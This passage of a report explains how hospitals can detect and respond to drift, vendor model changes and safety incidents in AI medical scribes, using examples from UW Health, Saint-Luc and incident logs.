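Changes to a hospital's own settings can cause drift. When UW Health introduced its scribe, it simplified the note template and removed a list of the visit's diagnoses. The share of diagnosis codes that matched the notes fell from 79% to 35%. After the team restored the list and retrained staff, the share returned to 80%.

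The team had also built a statistical alarm for drift. Every two weeks, it compared scribe users with any colleagues still waiting for the tool on three measures: time in notes, work after hours and use of the scribe. All three worsened over the four weeks when the template problem surfaced, but by amounts that chance could explain. Staff found the problem by reviewing 797 visits by hand.

Such reviews took professional coders almost 600 hours, so the team built an AI coder to do them instead. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the professional coders' scores, but it found only about two-thirds of the diagnosis codes that they did. It is probably good enough to detect a change, but less suitable for judging a single bill.

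Changes by the vendor are harder to detect because the vendor can replace a model without changing the product's version number. A hospital can check for this with a fixed set of test cases, such as recordings of 50 scripted visits, each with ten facts that the note must contain. It plays the recordings to the scribe several times at the start, to learn how much drafts of the same visit vary, and then once a month. If the scribe usually misses about 20 of the 500 facts and one month misses 45, the tool has probably changed. The hospital could test chart summaries the same way, using 50 charts kept unchanged in a test copy of the record.

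Routine usage figures can help boards date a change and identify its likely cause. If drafts become longer in every clinic on the same Tuesday, the cause is probably the supplier or a hospital-wide setting. If one clinic's edit rate falls gradually over six months, the doctors' habits may have changed. Taylor and colleagues advise tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for this reason.

A hospital that detects a new model should treat it as a new tool. Saint-Luc tests each candidate model on medical exam questions and its own set of tasks, then gives it to a group of experienced users for a fixed period before releasing or rejecting it. The hospital can also trace every answer to the version that produced it. Hospitals that rent an AI scribe can do this only if the contract requires the vendor to announce changes.

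### Incident reports and switching off

Because so few clinicians comment, a reporting button should require little input and automatically attach the draft and the signed note. Dai and colleagues found that many comments had nothing to do with safety and suggest prompting users specifically about safety risks. Someone must then respond to the reports. Saint-Luc's team sorts them as they arrive, investigates critical ones first and reviews them all monthly. The hospital must then find other patients with the same error, which requires knowing which notes began as drafts from the faulty version.

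Reports from elsewhere can help a board if read with care. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, describes Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland who reported that Abridge's notes were often inaccurate. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, and the entry does not establish how often errors occurred. Still, a board whose hospital uses Abridge has reason to ask its own clinicians whether they see the same problem.

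The stop rule set at approval covers a rising error rate, but some events justify switching a feature off without waiting for the rate to rise. The most important is one patient's information appearing in another's draft, because a single case shows that a basic safeguard has failed. Others are serious harm that investigators link to a draft, and a sudden fall in scores on the fixed test cases that the vendor can neither explain nor reverse. In some cases, the board could switch the feature off for only one section of the note or one specialty. It should also warn managers in advance, since doctors who lose their AI scribe overnight will need shorter clinics for a while.

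Most documented withdrawals involve low use. G2's *Ambient AI Scribe Adoption* (2026), a first-person post, describes a health system where three attempts to adopt a scribe did not last. Six weeks after the second launch, most physicians had gone back to typing notes after hours. The post also claims that the Permanente Medical Group changed vendors twice before finding a scribe it could use widely. The post is a weak source, but the pattern is believable. Johns Hopkins dropped an early version of Epic's hospital-course summaries without publishing the reason.

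Published accounts of a hospital withdrawing a drafting feature because its notes were unsafe are hard to find. Serious problems may be rare, or teams may fix them, as Duke and Canvas did. Hospitals may also keep quiet because publicising a dangerous feature invites questions about the notes already signed. If the tool is not a medical device, the FDA's rules on reporting device injuries do not apply, and hospitals that adopt it later may never hear about the problem.
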